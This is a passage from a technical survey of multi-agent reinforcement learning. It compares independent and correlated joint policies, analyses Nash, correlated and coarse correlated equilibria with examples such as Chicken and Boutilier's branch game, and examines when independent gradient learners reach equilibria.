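| MMM2 | 92.3 | 90.6 | 13.0 |

These results help explain why MAPPO did much better with shared networks than with separate ones in the experiments of Yu and colleagues. Labelled networks can give each agent a different policy, and they did at least as well as unlabelled ones on nearly every map, so having identical policies was probably not what helped. More likely, sharing helped because it pools the agents' experience and leaves fewer parameters to train. Fu and colleagues favour the second explanation.

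In simulated football, separate networks matched or beat labelled sharing in most scenarios. In an easy counter-attack, for example, they won 92.4% of the time, compared with 79.5% for labelled sharing. Fu and colleagues recommend always giving the policy some agent-specific information, and trying separate networks when there are few agents.

### Breaking ties with random numbers

Someone has to assign labels in advance. Copies that have no labels and observe the same things can still take different roles if each draws a random number and they compare the results. Patil, Malegaonkar and Christensen (2026), in *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination*, build this idea into a neural network they call Diamond Attention.

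At every step, each agent draws a number between 0 and 1 and broadcasts it to the team. The network then hides the features of lower-numbered teammates from each agent, so the agent with the highest number ignores its teammates, while the agent with the lowest takes all of them into account. All the agents use the same parameters, but they act differently because they see different features.

In the XOR game, Diamond Attention succeeded every time. Shared versions of IPPO, MAPPO and QMIX succeeded half the time when they drew their actions at random and never when they took the most likely action. Random numbers were not enough without the ranking. Removing the masking or replacing it with dropout, which switches off random parts of the network, reduced success to the same levels.

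In Diamond Attention, each agent acts on its own once the agents have received the numbers, so the joint policy is a product given what they now observe. Averaged over the numbers, the joint policy is a random choice between the two winning pairs, with a total correlation of 1 bit. The broadcast supplies that correlation, so the result is consistent with the theoretical limits on what a product can do. Game theorists study such shared signals through correlated equilibrium, in which no agent gains by departing from the action a signal recommends.

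The random numbers don't need many bits. Patil and colleagues show that if n identical agents each broadcast k random bits and have no other randomness, their best chance of choosing n different actions equals the chance that no two of their bit strings match. For two agents this is 1 − 2⁻ᵏ, or 50% with one bit each and 99.9% with ten. Five agents with ten bits each can succeed about 99% of the time.

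Learning to use the numbers is harder. With five agents and five actions, training did not converge, even with intermediate rewards. A network trained with two agents and three actions failed completely when a third agent was added.

The random ranking was unnecessary in a food-gathering task, where an unmasked version did about as well, presumably because agents in different places already had different observations. It did help in StarCraft when the team changed: a masked policy trained with five units won 49.7% of battles with eight, while the unmasked version won none. On the original task, the masked version won 83.2% of battles, compared with 100% for the unmasked one.

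### Choosing exactly two agents out of five

Gupta, Hare and colleagues (2026), in *Action-Graph Policies*, make a much stronger claim against separate policies. They argue that independent execution is "structurally suboptimal" because it cannot guarantee constraints on the whole team, such as having exactly K of N agents act. In their example, exactly two of five drones must climb to relay messages. If each climbs with probability p, the chance that exactly two do so is

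10 × p² × (1 − p)³.

The team's probability of success is largest at p = 0.4, where it equals 0.3456. The paper concludes that the team fails nearly 65% of the time "despite optimal independent policies".

The calculation assumes that all five drones climb with the same probability, but independent policies can use different probabilities. If drones 1 and 2 always climb and the other three never do, exactly two climb every time. This joint action is deterministic, so it factorises. The same solution works for any number K of N drones.

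A success rate of 0.3456 is the highest that five identical drones can reach with nothing to tell them apart. Independent drones would also succeed at this rate if they tried to copy an expert that picks one of the ten possible pairs at random to climb. The product policy closest to the expert's has each drone climb with probability 0.4, and the total correlation of the expert's policy is 1.53 bits.

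The formal proof has a similar problem. It starts with a game in which two agents score if their actions match, and includes the fact that independent policies solve this game. It then creates a gap between independent and joint policies by adding a hidden state, 0 or 1 with equal probability, which both actions must match. Neither agent sees this state, so independent policies succeed at most half the time, while a joint policy that sees it always succeeds. But a central controller that didn't see the state would also succeed at most half the time, so the gap comes from missing information and would remain even if the agents could correlate their actions perfectly.

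Some of the paper's argument does concern the product form. When exactly one of N agents is chosen uniformly at random, the joint distribution is not a product, and its distance from the closest product is its total correlation, (N − 1) log₂[N/(N − 1)]. Gupta and colleagues state a lower bound of log N, which is too high for more than two agents. With five agents, the distance is 1.29 bits, but their bound is log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits.

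The paper proposes policies that let agents exchange messages about their available actions before choosing. One proof relies on these messages to give all the agents the same random choice, but it also describes the messages as a deterministic function of fixed inputs, which cannot produce randomness. The agents would need to share a random draw, as in DMM and Diamond Attention. The method did far better than its competitors in the paper's experiments, but agents in the main test had private signals that mattered to the rest of the team. The messages could therefore have helped by passing on this information, whether or not they also helped agents correlate their actions.

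### Letting actions depend on other actions

Agents can express any joint policy if they choose in sequence and each sees the earlier choices. The chain rule of probability splits every joint distribution in this way:

π(a | s) = π₁(a₁ | s) × π₂(a₂ | s, a₁) × … × πₙ(aₙ | s, a₁, …, aₙ₋₁).

In the meal example, the first policy would choose vodka 10% of the time, and the second would look at the drink before choosing the food, so together they would never serve the wrong combination.

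Fu and colleagues tested sequential policies on the game in which four agents must choose four different actions. Only 24 of the 256 joint actions earn the reward. Separate policies learned one of the 24 and repeated it, while the sequential policy learned to use all of them. Both earned the full reward, so the sequential policy's only advantage was variety. It also learned more slowly, especially in games with many agents.

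Choosing actions in sequence sometimes led to new tactics. In one StarCraft battle, two marines stood still and took turns shooting, so the enemy kept changing direction and never reached either marine. Separate policies did not discover this tactic, though taking turns does not require randomness. They could express it if the marines' observations showed whose turn it was.

Choosing actions in a full sequence becomes slow in large teams, because the last agent must wait for all the others. Ding, Tang and Jing (2025), in *Action Dependency Graphs for Globally Optimal Coordinated Reinforcement Learning*, ask which dependencies a team can leave out. Their theory covers tasks in which the long-term value of a joint action is a sum of terms that each involve two agents. Two agents are linked if they share a term. In a chosen order, each agent must see the action of every earlier agent that is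 linked to it or to any agent after it. Then, if no agent can improve its choice given the actions it sees, the joint policy is optimal.

In one example, three agents are arranged in a line, with agent 2 linked to both of the others. The team earns 2 if all choose action 0 and 1.2 if all choose action 1. With separate policies, the team can get stuck at 1.2, because no agent gains by changing alone. If agent 2 sees agent 1's choice and agent 3 sees agent 2's, agent 1 can switch to 0 and the others will follow. If agents 1 and 3 choose separately and only agent 2 sees their choices, the team can still get stuck.

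In this example, separate policies could already express the best joint action, since all three agents could choose 0. The dependencies make that action easier to find. In practice the benefit was modest. Ding and colleagues found only a marginal gain in controlling nine traffic lights. On the StarCraft map MMM2, a few dependencies improved QMIX, but a full sequence made it worse.

Agents can also correlate their actions during training and act separately afterwards. In Li, Zhao and colleagues' *AgentMixer* (2025), a central network takes every agent's policy and the full state, and produces a correlated joint policy that the team uses to explore during training. A constraint keeps the most likely joint action equal to the combination of each agent's own most likely action. After training, each agent acts on its own observations without the central network, so the final joint policy is a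 product. On SMACv2, AgentMixer won 71% of five-against-five battles with Terran units, compared with 48% for MAPPO. The correlation during training may have helped the agents find better policies, but the final joint policy still cannot express behaviours that a product rules out.

These methods differ in what agents need when they act:

| Method | Joint policy given the state | Needed at run time |
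|---|---|---|
| Separate policies | Product | Each agent's own observation |
| Shared policy with labels | Product | A fixed label for each agent |
| AgentMixer | Product | Each agent's own observation |
| Diamond Attention | Can be correlated | One broadcast of random numbers per step |
| DMM | Can be correlated | Several rounds of messages between neighbours |
| Action dependency graph | Can be correlated | An agreed order and the actions of selected earlier agents |
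| Full sequence | Any | An agreed order and the actions of all earlier agents |

Agents that are set up together can start with the same seed for a random number generator and draw the same numbers at every step without exchanging messages. Two hunters could use this shared draw to decide which of them moves, so that each moves half the time and the pair never misses a stag. The seed works like an extra observation that both hunters share, and it fails if they lose count of the steps.

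## Nash equilibria made of separate policies

*Sample-Efficient Multi-Agent RL* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) defines a product policy as one in which each agent's random seed is independent of the others'. A Nash equilibrium is a product policy from which no agent can gain by changing only its own policy.

A "factorised Nash equilibrium profile" is an ordinary Nash equilibrium of a Markov game. The longer name makes the product form explicit, which is useful because some other kinds of equilibrium allow agents to correlate their actions.

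### The definition

Let π = (π₁, …, πₙ) be a set of policies that the agents execute independently, and let π₋ᵢ stand for the policies of everyone except agent i. Vᵢ(s; π) is agent i's value when play starts in state s. The profile π is a Nash equilibrium if

Vᵢ(s; πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) ≥ Vᵢ(s; πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ)

for every agent i, every state s and every alternative policy πᵢ′. It is an ε-approximate equilibrium if no agent can gain more than ε by changing its policy alone. The smallest ε for which this holds is the profile's Nash gap.

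When one hunter switches sides with probability 0.3 and the partner plays a best response, the gap is 3, because the first hunter could raise the value from 7 to 10. For the coin-tossing hunters, the gap is 0 although the value is only 5, so a small gap doesn't mean the team is doing well.

Some definitions are weaker because they compare values only from the start of the game. Song and colleagues, for example, use a single fixed starting state. Under such a definition, an agent's policy can be arbitrary in states that play never reaches.

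### Checking a profile

To check a profile of memoryless policies, we can solve one MDP for each agent, with the other agents' policies held fixed. Agent i's MDP has the transition probabilities

Tᵢ(s′ | s, aᵢ) = Σ π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | s) T(s′ | s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ),

where the sum runs over the other agents' joint actions a₋ᵢ. Its rewards are averages of the same kind. The profile is an equilibrium if every agent's current policy achieves the optimal value of its own MDP.

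We don't need to separately check policies that use memory or randomness, because every MDP has an optimal policy that uses neither. This argument relies on each agent observing the full state. Under partial observation, the best response may need memory, and the set of equilibria depends on what each agent observes.

For ten agents with six actions each, checking whether their separate policies form a Nash equilibrium involves ten MDPs with six actions per state, instead of one MDP with more than 60 million. Each agent's MDP uses rewards and transition probabilities averaged over the other agents' actions. These averages can still take a lot of computation, since the other nine agents have about 10 million joint actions, but a simulator can estimate them by sampling.

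### Why an equilibrium always exists

In *Equilibrium in a Stochastic n-Person Game*, Fink (1964) proved that every discounted Markov game with finitely many agents, states and actions has a Nash equilibrium in memoryless policies. Fink wrote the proof in terms of costs, but it works the same way for rewards. Takahashi proved a similar result in the same year.

A profile x gives each agent a separate probability distribution over its actions in each state. Agent i's best-response values against x can be found by guessing a value for every state and repeatedly updating the guesses. Each update replaces a state's guess with the highest expected total the agent can get from one action against x, counting its immediate reward plus the guessed value of the next state multiplied by the discount factor γ < 1. If two sets of guesses differ by at most d, the updated ones differ by at most γd, so repeated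 updates converge to the best-response values from any starting guess.

Let φ(x) be the set of all profiles in which every agent plays a best response to x. An agent's expected reward from one move is linear in its own action probabilities, so any mixture of two best responses is also a best response, which makes φ(x) convex. Fink also showed that if a sequence of profiles approaches x, and best responses to them approach some profile y, then y is a best response to x. By Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, some profile x therefore belongs to φ(x), which means that every policy in x is a best response to the others.

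The equilibrium is a product because every profile in the proof consists of separate distributions. It is also an equilibrium from every state, so it satisfies the stronger definition.

The agents may need to randomise to reach an equilibrium. Suppose one hunter wants to finish each step on the same side as the other, and the other wants to be alone. If both followed deterministic policies, the one who was losing could predict the other's move and would switch sides. They are in equilibrium if each chooses a side by tossing a coin. Common-payoff games with full observation always have a deterministic equilibrium, because some optimal joint policy is deterministic and no agent can improve on it.

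The existence of an equilibrium in memoryless policies can also depend on discounting. *A Stay-in-a-Set Game without a Stationary Equilibrium* (2019) constructs a finite two-player game without discounting, in which each player wants play to stay within a certain set of states forever. The game has approximate equilibria in memoryless policies, but no exact one. Fink's argument about sequences requires values to change smoothly, but without discounting they can jump when a probability reaches zero. For example, the chance of eventually leaving a state is 1 if a player leaves with probability 0.001 per step, but 0 if that probability is 0.

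Fink's theorem doesn't give a fast way to find the equilibrium. In general-sum games the task is PPAD-hard, according to *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026). PPAD is a class of search problems that always have a solution but have no known polynomial-time algorithm. The task is hard even in games with two players and one state. Computing an exact memoryless equilibrium of a discounted game with n players is complete for another class, FIXP, as *FIXP-membership via Convex Optimization* (2021) shows. Roughly, this makes it as hard as finding a fixed point of any function built from basic arithmetic.

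### A safe branch and a risky one

In a common-payoff game, every optimal factorised policy is an equilibrium, but the example of the coin-tossing hunters shows that some equilibria are not optimal. Peshkin and colleagues discuss another example, devised by Craig Boutilier, in which the agents avoid a risk in the poor equilibria.

Agent 1 starts by choosing between a safe branch and a risky one. On the safe branch, the team receives 5 whatever the agents do next. On the risky branch, both agents choose a or b at the same time, and the team receives 10 if they match and −10 if they don't. Both agents see which branch they are on.

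The game has two optimal equilibria. In both, agent 1 takes the risky branch, and then both agents choose a in one equilibrium and b in the other. In other equilibria, agent 1 takes the safe branch. Whether it should do so depends on how predictable agent 2 is.

Let q be the probability that agent 2 would choose a on the risky branch. If agent 1 took that branch and chose a, the team would receive on average

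10q − 10(1 − q) = 20q − 10.

If agent 1 chose b, the average would be 10 − 20q. The safe branch is a best response only if neither average exceeds 5, which requires 0.25 ≤ q ≤ 0.75. With q = 0.9, for example, agent 1 could earn 8 by taking the risky branch and choosing a.

Agent 2 has no reason to change q, because the team receives 5 on the safe branch for any q. So there is an equilibrium for every q from 0.25 to 0.75. Agent 1's plan for the risky branch can also be anything, since play never reaches that branch.

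Most of these equilibria disappear if we require best responses in every state, including states that play never reaches. The risky branch has only three pairs of mutual best responses: both agents choose a, both choose b, or both toss fair coins. The first two make the branch worth 10, so agent 1 would take it. Only the coin tosses, which make it worth 0, are compatible with choosing the safe branch, so only one safe equilibrium remains.

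The team can stay at a payoff of 5 because reaching 10 may require both agents to change their policies at the same time. The product form doesn't cause the lower payoff, since the best joint policies are deterministic and therefore factorise. Missing information doesn't cause it either, since both agents see the full state. Peshkin and colleagues also trained agents on this game, and which equilibrium such agents reach depends on how they learn.

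### Changing one step at a time

A policy is agent-by-agent optimal if, in every state, no agent can gain by changing its action for one step and then returning to its original policy. In symbols, for every state s and agent i,

V(s; π) = max E[Q(s, a)],

where Q(s, a) is the value of taking joint action a in state s and following π afterwards. The maximum is over agent i's action probabilities, while the other agents draw their actions from π₋ᵢ.

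Ding and colleagues proved in 2025 that, for separate policies in discounted common-payoff games, this condition is equivalent to a Nash equilibrium, even though a Nash equilibrium requires that no agent can gain by changing its whole policy.

Suppose an agent can't gain by following a new policy for one step and then returning to the old one. It can't gain by following the new policy for two steps either, because the second changed step doesn't help, and without it only a one-step change remains. The same reasoning covers any number of steps. As that number grows, discounting shrinks the effect of the eventual return to the old policy towards zero, so following the new policy forever doesn't help either.

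Conversely, suppose a one-step change would help an agent in some state. The agent can make that change whenever it visits the state and keep the rest of its policy the same. This raises its value in that state, so the original profile was not an equilibrium. Ding and colleagues' proof of this direction skips the step of confining the change to one state, but the result holds.

The equivalence can fail if we measure value only from the start of the game. Ding and colleagues assume that play can start in any state with positive probability, but in Boutilier's game it always starts with agent 1's choice of branch. Suppose agent 1 takes the safe branch but would choose a on the risky one, where agent 2 would choose a with probability 0.3. These policies are an equilibrium when value is measured from the start. But on the risky branch, agent 1 could raise the average payoff from −4 to 4 by choosing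 b, so the profile is not agent-by-agent optimal.

### When one-agent changes are enough

Ding and colleagues point out that if the long-term value of a joint action is a sum of terms that each depend on one agent's action, then a team that no single agent can improve must be doing as well as possible. Each agent can maximise its own term without considering what the others do.

In 1962, Radner proved a less restrictive condition for a team, the economists' term for several people who minimise a shared cost, each with different information. In a static team, no one's actions affect what the others observe. *On the Existence of Optimal Policies* (Gupta, Yüksel and colleagues, 2015) summarises Radner's result that, in a class of static teams whose cost is continuously differentiable and strictly convex, the team optimum is the only solution that no single member can improve.

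Both properties of the cost matter. Suppose that two agents choose numbers x and y and want to minimise

(x − 1)² + (y − 1)² + 4(x − y)².

If neither agent can reduce the cost alone, both partial derivatives are zero. A strictly convex function has at most one such point, its minimum. Here the minimum is at x = y = 1, where the cost is 0.

If 4|x − y| replaces 4(x − y)², the cost is still strictly convex but is not differentiable where x = y. At x = y = 0 the cost is 2. If one agent moves a small distance d towards 1, the move itself lowers the cost by about 2d, but the mismatch adds 4d, so neither agent moves alone. If both moved to 1, the cost would fall to 0.

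The hunters' problem is smooth but has the wrong shape. If the hunters finish a step on the left with probabilities x and y, they meet with probability

xy + (1 − x)(1 − y).

At x = y = 0.5 this equals 0.5, and neither hunter can change it alone. It rises to 0.5 + 2d² if both raise their probabilities by d, and falls to 0.5 − 2d² if one raises theirs by d and the other lowers theirs by d. The coin-toss equilibrium is therefore a saddle point, which Radner's condition would rule out. The saddle arises because the product form multiplies the agents' probabilities. A central controller's expected reward for the step is linear in the probabilities of the joint actions, so the controller could always improve on 0.5 by moving probability towards a joint action in which the hunters meet.

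Many Markov games are also not static teams, because one agent's action changes what another sees later. Gupta, Yüksel and colleagues cite a two-agent problem by Witsenhausen in which the second agent sees a noisy version of the first agent's action. The cost is quadratic and all the noise is Gaussian, but once the second agent responds optimally, the cost is no longer convex in the first agent's strategy, and the optimal solution is not linear. In static problems with quadratic cost and Gaussian noise, a linear solution that no single agent can improve is optimal for the team.

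### Following a shared signal

Other equilibrium concepts drop the product form. Suppose that a trusted device draws a joint action from a distribution σ and privately recommends to each agent its own part. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no agent can gain by departing from its recommendation while the others follow theirs. For a game with a single step, this means that

Σ σ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) [Rᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) − Rᵢ(aᵢ′, a₋ᵢ)] ≥ 0

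for every agent i, recommended action aᵢ and alternative aᵢ′, where the sum runs over the others' joint actions. In Song and colleagues' version for Markov games, an agent's departure may also depend on the history of play.

A coarse correlated equilibrium is easier to satisfy than a correlated equilibrium, because an agent must decide whether to ignore the device before it sees any recommendation. In rock-paper-scissors, suppose the device picks one of the three moves at random and recommends it to both players. A player who ignores the device gains nothing, because the opponent is equally likely to make each move, so this is a coarse correlated equilibrium. It isn't a correlated equilibrium, because a player who is told to play rock knows that the opponent will play rock too, and can win with paper.

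Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium, and every correlated equilibrium is a coarse correlated one. The reverse is not true in either case.

### The game of Chicken

In Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each chooses whether to swerve or drive straight. In a common version, the payoffs are as follows, with driver 1's first:

| | Driver 2 swerves | Driver 2 drives straight |
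|---|---|---|
| **Driver 1 swerves** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| **Driver 1 drives straight** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

In each of the two deterministic Nash equilibria, one driver swerves and the other goes straight. To find the equilibrium in which both randomise, let p be the probability that the other driver swerves. Swerving has an expected payoff of 6p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 4p, and driving straight has an expected payoff of 7p. These are equal when p = 2/3, where each driver's expected payoff is 14/3, or about 4.67, and the drivers crash one time in nine.

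With a shared signal, the two drivers can avoid crashing. Suppose a device picks one of the three outcomes without a crash, each with probability 1/3, and tells each driver whether to swerve or go straight. Each driver's average payoff is (6 + 2 + 7)/3 = 5, and neither gains by disobeying. A driver told to swerve knows that the other is equally likely to swerve or go straight, so swerving has an expected payoff of 4 and going straight 3.5. A driver told to go straight knows that the other will swerve, so obeying gives 7 and swerving gives 6.

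If both drivers always swerved, which is a product policy, each would receive 6, so the product form alone doesn't explain why independent drivers get less than 5. But each could then gain by driving straight, so this policy is not an equilibrium. The signal helps by making a better outcome stable. In a common-payoff game with full observation, a signal can't raise the best value an equilibrium can reach, because an optimal deterministic policy is already an equilibrium.

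### Removing the signal

If the signal disappears, each driver could still choose each action as often as before, but independently of the other driver. The resulting joint distribution is the product of the correlated equilibrium's marginals. The table shows the results for three correlated equilibria of Chicken. The last column is the most a driver could earn by changing strategy alone without the signal.

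| Signal | Payoff with signal | Chance that each driver swerves | Payoff without signal | Best payoff from changing alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of the three safe outcomes, equally likely | 5.00 | 2/3 | 4.67 | 4.67 |
| One driver swerves, and a fair coin decides which | 4.50 | 1/2 | 3.75 | 4.00 |
| Both swerve half the time, and otherwise a fair coin decides which | 5.25 | 3/4 | 5.06 | 5.25 |

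With the first signal, the marginals happen to form the mixed Nash equilibrium, so the drivers lose payoff but neither has a reason to change. The marginals from the other two signals do not form an equilibrium. For example, after the coin signal disappears, a driver would do better to swerve every time.

In some games, the marginals of every coarse correlated equilibrium form a Nash equilibrium. Kalogiannis and Panageas (2023), in *Zero-sum Polymatrix Markov Games*, call this "equilibrium collapse". The simplest case is a two-player zero-sum Markov game with a correlated policy σ that depends only on the current state and, in a fixed-length game, the step number.

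Let v be the amount that player 2 receives on average under σ, and player 1 pays. Let σ₁ and σ₂ be the players' marginal policies, and let V(π₁, π₂) be player 2's value when they play independently. A player who ignores the signal faces only the other's marginal. If σ is a coarse correlated equilibrium, then for all policies π₁ and π₂,

V(σ₁, π₂) ≤ v ≤ V(π₁, σ₂).

The left inequality holds because player 2 can't gain by ignoring the signal, and the right inequality holds because player 1 can't either. Setting π₂ = σ₂ on the left gives V(σ₁, σ₂) ≤ v, and setting π₁ = σ₁ on the right gives V(σ₁, σ₂) ≥ v. So the independent policies σ₁ and σ₂ have value v. By the same inequalities, neither player can improve on v alone, so the policies are a Nash equilibrium. If σ is an ε-approximate equilibrium, the same argument gives a Nash gap of at most 2ε.

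With the rock-paper-scissors signal, for example, each player's marginal policy is to play each move with probability 1/3, and two players who do this independently are in a Nash equilibrium.

The proof fails in Chicken because the drivers don't share one number v. Under the coin signal, each driver receives 4.5, and a driver who ignores the signal receives at most 4. Without the signal, always swerving still gives 4, because that payoff depends only on how often the other driver swerves, but randomising independently with the same marginals gives only 3.75. Both drivers can lose when the correlation disappears, whereas in a zero-sum game one player's loss would be the other's gain.

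### More than two agents

With three agents, a correlated equilibrium may not remain an equilibrium when the agents randomise independently, even if their rewards add up to zero. For example, we could add a bystander to Chicken who makes no choices and whose reward is minus the drivers' total. The game would then be zero-sum, but the drivers' incentives would be the same. If they kept the action probabilities from the coin signal but randomised independently, the result would still not be a Nash equilibrium.

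Kalogiannis and Panageas find that collapse does occur in a class of polymatrix games, which can have more than two agents. Each agent plays a separate two-player game with each of its neighbours, uses the same action in all of them, and receives the sum of the results as its reward. The rewards of all the agents must add up to zero, but those in a single pairing need not. The pairings may change from state to state. Chicken with a bystander is not a polymatrix game, because the bystander's loss depends on the combination of the drivers' actions.

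An additional condition for Markov games is switching control, which means that in each state only one agent's action affects the probabilities of the next state. This agent can differ between states. Games in which agents take turns are a special case.

Kalogiannis and Panageas prove the result with a nonlinear program, but adding up values also shows why it holds. Let Dᵢ be the most agent i could earn by ignoring the signal while everyone else follows it. Agent i's expected reward depends only on the other agents' separate marginals because rewards come from pairs of agents, and so does the distribution of the next state because one agent controls each transition. Agent i could therefore still earn Dᵢ if the others used their marginals independently.

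Without the signal, each agent therefore falls short of its best response by Dᵢ minus its current value. The current values add up to zero, so the shortfalls add up to the sum of the Dᵢ. In an ε-approximate coarse correlated equilibrium, each Dᵢ is at most ε more than the agent's value under the signal, and those values also add up to zero, so the total shortfall is at most nε. Since no shortfall can be negative, no agent can gain more than nε by changing its policy alone. If the coarse correlated equilibrium is exact, every shortfall is zero.

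The condition on transitions is necessary for this result. In a counterexample by Kalogiannis and Panageas, two agents can each take a reward of 0.05 at each of two steps. If both take it at the first step, the game moves to a state where each loses 0.5. A third agent makes no choices, and its reward brings the total to zero. The paper's verbal description swaps the destinations of the move after the first step, but its formulas match the description given here.

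If a signal picks one of the two agents at random to take the reward at each step, each earns 0.05 on average, and neither can gain by ignoring the signal. If each agent instead decides independently, taking the reward with probability 0.5, both take it at the first step a quarter of the time, and each one's average falls to −0.081. An agent could then get back to 0.05 by waiting at the first step and taking the reward at the second. The rewards satisfy the polymatrix condition, and the third agent gains whatever the other two lose, but the transition after a clash hurts both agents, much as a crash does in Chicken.

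Collapse is useful because coarse correlated equilibria are easier to compute. Song and colleagues cite a result that, in the worst case, any method for finding an approximate Nash equilibrium needs a number of samples that grows exponentially with the number of agents, even if the game has one step and each agent has two actions. For coarse correlated equilibria, Li, Chi and colleagues (2022), in *Minimax-Optimal Multi-Agent RL in Markov Games With a Generative Model*, give an algorithm that needs about

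H⁴S(A₁ + … + Aₙ)/ε²

samples from a simulator, ignoring logarithmic factors. Here H is the number of steps, S is the number of states, and Aᵢ is the number of actions available to agent i. For ten agents with six actions each, the sum in brackets is 60, while the number of joint actions is more than 60 million.

In zero-sum polymatrix games with switching control, a designer can therefore find a Nash equilibrium by computing a coarse correlated equilibrium and giving each agent its marginal policy. Kalogiannis and Panageas show that this takes polynomial time for a given accuracy. If the game has no fixed end, the resulting policies may depend on the step number as well as the state. Their paper leaves open whether there is an efficient method for zero-sum polymatrix games in which several agents control the transitions. The marginal policies can fail to form a Nash equilibrium in those games,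 but this doesn't rule out other approaches.

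## When independent learners reach an equilibrium

A designer who can simulate the whole game can compute an equilibrium and give each agent its part, but independent learners have to find one from their own experience while the other agents are also changing their policies. Whether they succeed depends on the type of game, the learning rule and what each agent can measure.

### A changing environment

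An agent faces an ordinary MDP only while the other agents' policies stay fixed. Whenever another agent updates its policy, the MDP changes, which makes the environment non-stationary. The usual convergence proofs for single-agent methods such as Q-learning assume a fixed MDP, so they don't apply here.

For example, if one hunter switches sides with probability 0.3, the second hunter learns to switch when the two are apart. If the first hunter later switches with probability 0.9, staying becomes the better choice, and the second hunter's estimates for this state are out of date.

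Learning can also cycle. If both hunters usually stay when they are apart, each one's best response is to switch. If both then switch, they remain apart, and each one's best response is now to stay. Smaller updates can break the cycle. Suppose the hunters switch with probabilities 0.2 and 0.4, and each update moves them a tenth of the way towards their best responses. After two updates, the probabilities are about 0.35 and 0.51. The second hunter now switches more often than not, so the first does better by staying, and from then on the first hunter's probability moves towards 0 and the second's towards 1.

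### Separate gradients on a shared reward

The changing environment does no harm to agents that learn by policy gradient if they all receive the same reward. Peshkin and colleagues proved that when such agents learn separately, together they make exactly the same updates as a central learner training the same product of policies.

After an episode, a policy-gradient learner estimates how the value depends on a policy parameter w. For each step t with reward rₜ, it adds

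γᵗ rₜ × Σ ∂ ln π(aₖ | hₖ)/∂w,

where the sum runs over the steps k up to t, and hₖ is what the policy has to go on at step k. Actions that come before high rewards therefore become more likely. For a product of policies, the logarithm splits into one term per agent:

ln π(a | h) = ln π₁(a₁ | h₁) + … + ln πₙ(aₙ | hₙ).

If w belongs to agent i's policy, the other terms don't depend on it, so

∂ ln π(a | h)/∂w = ∂ ln πᵢ(aᵢ | hᵢ)/∂w.

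Agent i can calculate this from its own observations and actions, and it already receives the shared reward. If all agents update after the same episodes with the same step size, their combined update is the same as the central learner's. Each agent's environment keeps changing, but the team is climbing a fixed function that maps all the agents' parameters to the team's value.

The theorem also holds under partial observation, but it requires each agent to have its own parameters. If the agents shared w, the derivative would contain a term for every agent, and no agent could calculate it alone. The central learner in the theorem is limited to product policies, so the result doesn't compare separate learning with a controller that can correlate actions.

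Peshkin and colleagues tested the method on Boutilier's game, in which a safe branch pays 5 and a risky one pays 10 or −10. All ten runs ended with values close to 10, although typical runs first moved towards the safe branch. Let p be the probability that agent 1 takes the risky branch, and let r and q be the probabilities that agents 1 and 2 choose action a there. Ignoring discounting, the average payoff is

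5(1 − p) + 10p(2r − 1)(2q − 1).

Its derivative with respect to q is 20p(2r − 1). The agents used a softmax, which converts weights into probabilities above 0, so p stayed positive and agent 2 still gained by favouring whichever action agent 1 favoured. Once (2r − 1)(2q − 1) exceeds 0.5, the risky branch has a higher expected reward than the safe one, and agent 1 starts choosing it more often again.

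Another experiment used a small soccer game in which two learning players saw only the squares next to them and who had the ball. The separate gradient learners did considerably better than a central Q-learner that received both players' observations. This doesn't show that separate learning was better, because only the gradient learners could use stochastic policies, which can help when different situations look the same.

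### Local optima and equilibria

Gradient learning can stop at a local optimum, where no small change to the parameters raises the value. Peshkin and colleagues claim that every strict Nash equilibrium is a local optimum. An equilibrium is strict if any agent that changes its policy alone lowers its own value.

Their proof notes that the value falls when either agent changes its parameters alone, and concludes that it falls in every direction. This leaves out directions in which both agents change at once. Suppose two agents have one parameter each, x and y, and the team's value is

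V = −x² − y² + 3xy.

At x = y = 0, the value is 0. If only one agent moves by d, the value falls to −d², so this is a strict equilibrium. But if both move by d, it rises to −2d² + 3d² = d². The equilibrium is a saddle point, and gradient learners that start near it will usually move away.

The claim does hold when agents see the full state and use tabular policies, which have a separate probability for each action in each state. A strict equilibrium must then be deterministic. If a best response mixed two actions in a state, both would be equally good, and the agent could drop one without losing anything.

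For example, suppose two hunters both finish a step on the left, and then start finishing on the right with small probabilities d and e. They meet with probability

(1 − d)(1 − e) + de = 1 − d − e + 2de.

With d = e = 0.1 this is 0.82, so the joint change lowers the payoff. Each hunter's change reduces the payoff in proportion to its size, while the gain from changing together is proportional to the product of the two sizes, which is much smaller when both are small. The same reasoning applies to deterministic strict equilibria in games with many states. The saddle example has no first-order losses, so the joint term can outweigh the others.

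Peshkin and colleagues also show that some local optima are not equilibria. They describe a value function with two peaks along one agent's parameter. An agent on the lower peak could gain by jumping to the higher one, but every small step lowers the value.

This can happen when the policy class is restricted. Suppose an agent acts twice without knowing which step it is on. It earns 10 for choosing A both times, 6 for choosing B both times, and nothing otherwise. If it chooses A with probability p each time, its value is

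10p² + 6(1 − p)².

At p = 0 the value is 6, and raising p to 0.1 lowers it to 4.96, although p = 1 would give 10. An agent that saw the step and its first action could use a different probability in each situation. It could learn to choose A after A, and then to choose A at the start, without passing through a worse policy. To learn to choose A after A, it would sometimes need to start in the state after A.

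Suppose agents have tabular policies, observe the full state, and start in every state with positive probability. Then an agent that can gain by changing its policy can also gain by some arbitrarily small change. This property, called gradient domination, comes from single-agent theory. In a common-payoff game, it means that every local optimum for gradient learners is an equilibrium.

### Markov potential games

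The same reasoning applies to some games in which agents have different rewards. Leonardos, Overman and colleagues (2021), in *Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games*, study games with a potential function Φ. Whenever one agent alone changes its policy from πᵢ to πᵢ′,

Φ(s; πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) − Φ(s; πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) = Vᵢ(s; πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) − Vᵢ(s; πᵢ, π₋ᵢ)

in every state s. A common-payoff game is a special case in which Φ is the shared value.

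Each agent's value is therefore the potential Φ plus a term that doesn't depend on its own policy, so the value and Φ have the same gradient with respect to that policy. When each agent does gradient ascent on its own value, the agents are jointly doing gradient ascent on Φ, even if they have no information about Φ.

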